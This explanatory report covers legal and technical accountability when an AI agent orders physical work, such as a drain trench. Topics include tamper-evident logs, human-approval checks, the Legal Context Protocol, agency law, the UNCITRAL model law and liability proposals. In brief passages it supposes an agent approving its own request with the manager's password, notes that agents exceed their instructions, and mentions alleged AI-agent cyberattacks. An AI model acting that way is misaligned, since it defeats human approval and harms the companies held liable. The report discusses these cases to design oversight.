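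The log should include checks that failed or got no answer, and the name of anyone who overrode them. Otherwise nobody could tell later that the attendant had tried to reach the park operator at 07:50 and failed.

The log also has to show that the manager personally approved the mandate. If the agent can use the manager's password, it could approve its own request, and the log would look the same as if the manager had done so. iProov, which sells face verification and so has a commercial interest in the problem, has released open-source software called the Human Approval and Presence Specification. It ties an approval to evidence an agent can't supply, such as a live face.

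### Hash-chained logs and their witnesses

After a costly mistake, any party may be tempted to improve its log. A hash chain makes this harder. As in the register for X-17's start-up programs, the log stores with each entry eᵢ a hash that also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Anyone who changes or deletes entry 12 therefore changes the stored value for every later entry.

However, the log's owner can recalculate all those values and present a new chain that looks intact, so an outside party needs to hold a record of the original. Suppose the contractor's office had in fact opened the e-mail at 17:30 on Wednesday, ignored it, and deleted the entry on Friday. If its software had sent the latest hash to the excavator firm on Wednesday evening and received a signed receipt, no hash in the shortened log would match the one it sent. The receipt also proves that the entries existed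 by Wednesday evening, even if the contractor's own clock was wrong.

Neither the chain nor the receipt can show that an event went unlogged. If someone reads the e-mail on a private phone and the log covers only the office computer, the log is intact but misleading. The letting company should therefore keep its own evidence of the change, preferably a signed acknowledgement from the contractor.

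### What a photograph can't show

A signed photograph can prove which camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it shows the right trench. A close-up of wet soil and a broken pipe looks much the same on either side of Building B. A phone can attach its coordinates to the photograph, but its owner may be able to falsify them.

A more useful photograph would include a corner of the building, a measuring staff and the painted outline with the mandate's version number. If the number was 1, the letting company would know the crew had used the old order. Someone should take the picture before the contractor refills the trench and covers the pipe.

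A good photograph of the right trench doesn't show that the drain works. To test that, one person can run water inside Building B while another watches for it at the next manhole. The second person should preferably not work for the contractor, because the contractor gets paid if the test succeeds.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The parties may also disagree about the terms of the order. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which administers the settlement of disputes outside court, and the company Integra Ledger launched an open standard for recording such terms. Under the method described in the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and compares their hash with the one quoted for the transaction. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side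 can recalculate the hash from its own copy without trusting the other's files.

The terms can name the governing law and a way to resolve disputes, so the letting company and the contractor wouldn't have to argue about those later. But the protocol doesn't block a bad transaction, and the Association states that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. In the drain repair, it could prove that Monday's terms specified the east side, but nobody disputes that, and it wouldn't show when the contractor learned of the change. Because the letting company pays only after completion, the parties should exchange the hash at the time of the order instead of waiting for the payment.

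The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists 17 founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol, including Google, IBM and Wayfair, in addition to the two organisations that launched it. Contributing to the protocol doesn't mean using it, and there seem to be no public figures on transactions that rely on it. Such figures could still mislead, because a draft from before the launch requires only a small file on a web server and no hash. A company could adopt that version without producing the proof that the Association describes.

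A related protocol, x401, lets an online service request proof of who authorized an agent's actions, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The contractor could use it to ask who at the letting company authorized the order.

### What the EU will require machines to log

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, contains three relevant logging duties. Machines must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in software that is critical for compliance with the safety rules. They must also be able to keep a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based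 safety systems, and those data must remain available for one year.

These logs would help to establish whether someone had changed X-17's safety software before an accident. The Regulation doesn't require them to record who ordered the trench, under which version of the mandate, or whether the park operator had agreed. The five-year and one-year logs are kept only to demonstrate to a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the contractor can't rely on the Regulation to obtain them. The Regulation also applies only to machines that reach the market from that date on, so X-17, which is already in the firm's fleet, would normally fall outside it.

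The hire contract should therefore require a log of orders and checks and specify how long to keep it. In England, a party generally has six years to sue for breach of an ordinary contract, so a log kept for only one year could be deleted well before a claim is made.

### Why the AI agent is not a legal agent

In US law, agency is a relationship between persons. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The Restatement is a private organisation's summary of the law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Software can't give legal consent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a US textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

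This doesn't make the agent's orders void. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, allows software on both sides to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the result. Legally, the letting company placed the order, using the software as a tool.

A lawyer would therefore draw the delegation chain differently. The manager is the letting company's legal agent, the AI system is a tool, and the contractor is normally the other party to a contract with the company. The excavator firm's contract is with the contractor, so the firm has to claim its fee from the contractor even though its grant leads back to the letting company.

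Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to perform functions that the legal agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The legal agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the letting company had hired a property manager to arrange repairs, and the property manager had asked a surveyor to place the order, the surveyor could be a subagent. The AI agent can't appoint a subagent because it isn't a legal agent.

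### When someone may rely on withdrawn authority

Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants them to act that way. The principal can revoke this authority, but under section 3.10 the revocation takes effect only when the legal agent has notice of it.

Under section 2.03, someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that they may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues.

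Suppose the letting company tells its manager on Tuesday that she may no longer order repairs, but tells nobody else. On Wednesday she orders a new gutter from a roofer who has taken her orders for years. She has no actual authority, yet the company probably has to pay the roofer, who had no way to know about a change that the company could have reported with one phone call.

German law reaches a similar result by statute. If the company itself had told the roofer that the manager could act for it, she could still bind the company in dealings with him until it told him her authority had ended, unless he already knew or should have known.

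Apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent, according to *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. If the letting company's AI agent claims to a contractor that it has authority to spend €10,000, that claim alone doesn't bind the company. The contractor needs something from the company, such as a signed mandate.

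A signed mandate can help either side. If it sets a limit of €4,000, the contractor has good grounds to rely on the agent up to that amount, but not for €10,000. If the mandate also names a server that gives its current status, a US court might find it unreasonable for the contractor to rely on a three-day-old copy without checking. The risk of such a ruling may give contractors a stronger incentive to check than any technical standard.

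### How UNCITRAL's model law attributes an order

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. This template has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

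Several companies may help run one agent. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. In the drain repair, all three point to the letting company as the user, even if another firm supplies the agent and runs it on its own servers. The model law leaves open any claim the letting company may have against that supplier.

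An unexpected result doesn't prevent attribution. Under the optional article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the agent ordered a 60 m trench for a pipe 10 m long, a contractor who had seen the plan might be unable to enforce the order. Article 8 wouldn't help with the east-side trench, because that was what the letting company wanted on Monday.

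Attribution only identifies the person whose liability a court should assess. The guide leaves the rules on liability to other law. Under Article 10, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system.

Article 6 could help to prevent the dispute, because it recognises contracts whose terms incorporate information from a source that changes. The purchase order could state that the trench's location is the one on the letting company's server when digging starts. The contractor would then have to check the server, and could reasonably ask for payment if a late change wasted a day. Companies can agree to such a term without waiting for a statute. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is part of a joint project with UNCITRAL that is developing model clauses, partly because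 legislation will probably take time.

### Payment, land and safety

| Question | Trench on the east side, as ordered on Monday | Trench on the west side, on the attendant's initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letting company owe the price? | Probably, unless its change already bound the contractor | Only if the parties had changed the order, or the company accepts the work |
| Has anyone infringed the park operator's rights? | Not by digging there, because Tuesday's permission covered it | In English law, probably yes |
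| Who has to keep the trench safe? | The companies that manage and carry out the work | The same companies |

The first question is one of contract law. The agent was within its mandate when it placed Monday's order, so Wednesday's change didn't undo the existing contract. In English law, a customer can't normally change a contract alone unless the contract allows it. Many building contracts allow it, usually with an adjustment to the price. The dispute would then depend on whether an unopened e-mail counts as notice. In US law, people can have notice of something they have reason to know, so a court might ask why the contractor left a customer's e-mail unread until the work was done. Including a clause that fixes when a change takes effect would cost much less than having this dispute.

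The second question is about the park operator, who is not a party to that contract. In English law, someone who deliberately digs in another person's ground without permission commits trespass, even if they honestly believe they have it. Moving X-17 to the west side would therefore have given the park operator a claim. If the manager had told the attendant to do it, the letting company could be liable too.

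Damage to a cable is a separate issue, because permission to dig doesn't excuse careless digging. In England, a customer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, with some exceptions. In the US, section 7.07 of the Restatement makes employers liable for employees acting within the scope of their employment, and defines an employee by the employer's right to control the manner and means of the work. An attendant from a marketplace may look like an independent contractor on paper, but a court might consider them an employee if the excavator firm's AI agent directs every step by phone.

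Safety duties apply regardless of who pays for the trench. In Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 require a commercial client to make suitable arrangements for managing a project. If more than one contractor is likely to work on it, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. If it doesn't, it must perform their duties itself. A letting company that leaves everything to its agent could fail to make these appointments and take on those duties without knowing it. A delegation chain can help show who had control of the trench, but signing a grant doesn't transfer a duty that the law places on the client.

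### The nearest court cases

No widely known judgment deals with physical work that an AI agent commissioned, though a small-claims court could have decided such a case without anyone reporting it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two digital cases that come closer than most. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In Mobley v Workday (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

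Both decisions keep responsibility with a legal person, but neither involved a chain of contractors, a landowner or an order that had changed. In a third case, still pending, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its AI agents. The state claims that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards.

### Three proposals for new rules

Blycha and colleagues argue that technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that links every AI system to an identified legal person, with legal conditions that software checks before each act. A company could then refuse unregistered agents. Relying mainly on Australian and English cases, they also reject the excuse that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. They argue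 that the kind of harm only needs to be foreseeable, and that AI agents are known to exceed their instructions.

The main objection to tracing everything back to the principal is that the principal may have had little chance to prevent the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider this tracing necessary but insufficient, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. The objection is weaker in the drain case, since the letting company chose to use an agent, set its limits and can insure itself.

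Another approach spreads liability along the chain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) studies crimes that an AI agent organises through hired workers. People who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime are usually innocent, and the person who used them is guilty. But if an AI agent goes beyond its user's lawful instructions, there may be no guilty person, because software can't have criminal intent. Krook therefore proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or fault, for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. Developers would be liable for public harm and systemic risks.

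Strict liability reaches even the people who know least. An attendant who has seen only a short posting is also the easiest person to find afterwards. Strict liability might make workers ask more questions, but only if someone answers them. For civil claims, it seems fairer to make each company answer to the one that hired it, much as a legal agent already answers for a subagent, and to hold the attendant responsible only for what they could see and stop.

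Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and would act only through a digital certificate that it could delegate in limited portions. The owners would be identifiable, and could be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Because the AI systems would need the A-corp's money and computing power for their own goals, Arbel and colleagues expect them to avoid behaviour that leads to damages. Existing company law doesn't readily allow AI systems to run a company. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

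An A-corp could also protect its owners from claims by the people it harms. If an A-corp with €1,000 in its account orders a trench that cuts a €30,000 cable, the cable's owner could win in court but recover at most €1,000, unless the human owners were at fault. The threat of losing €1,000 also gives the AI systems that run the A-corp little incentive to be careful. Legislators could require an A-corp to carry insurance before it may order excavation, which would give the insurer a reason to ask who checks the mandate on the morning of the job.
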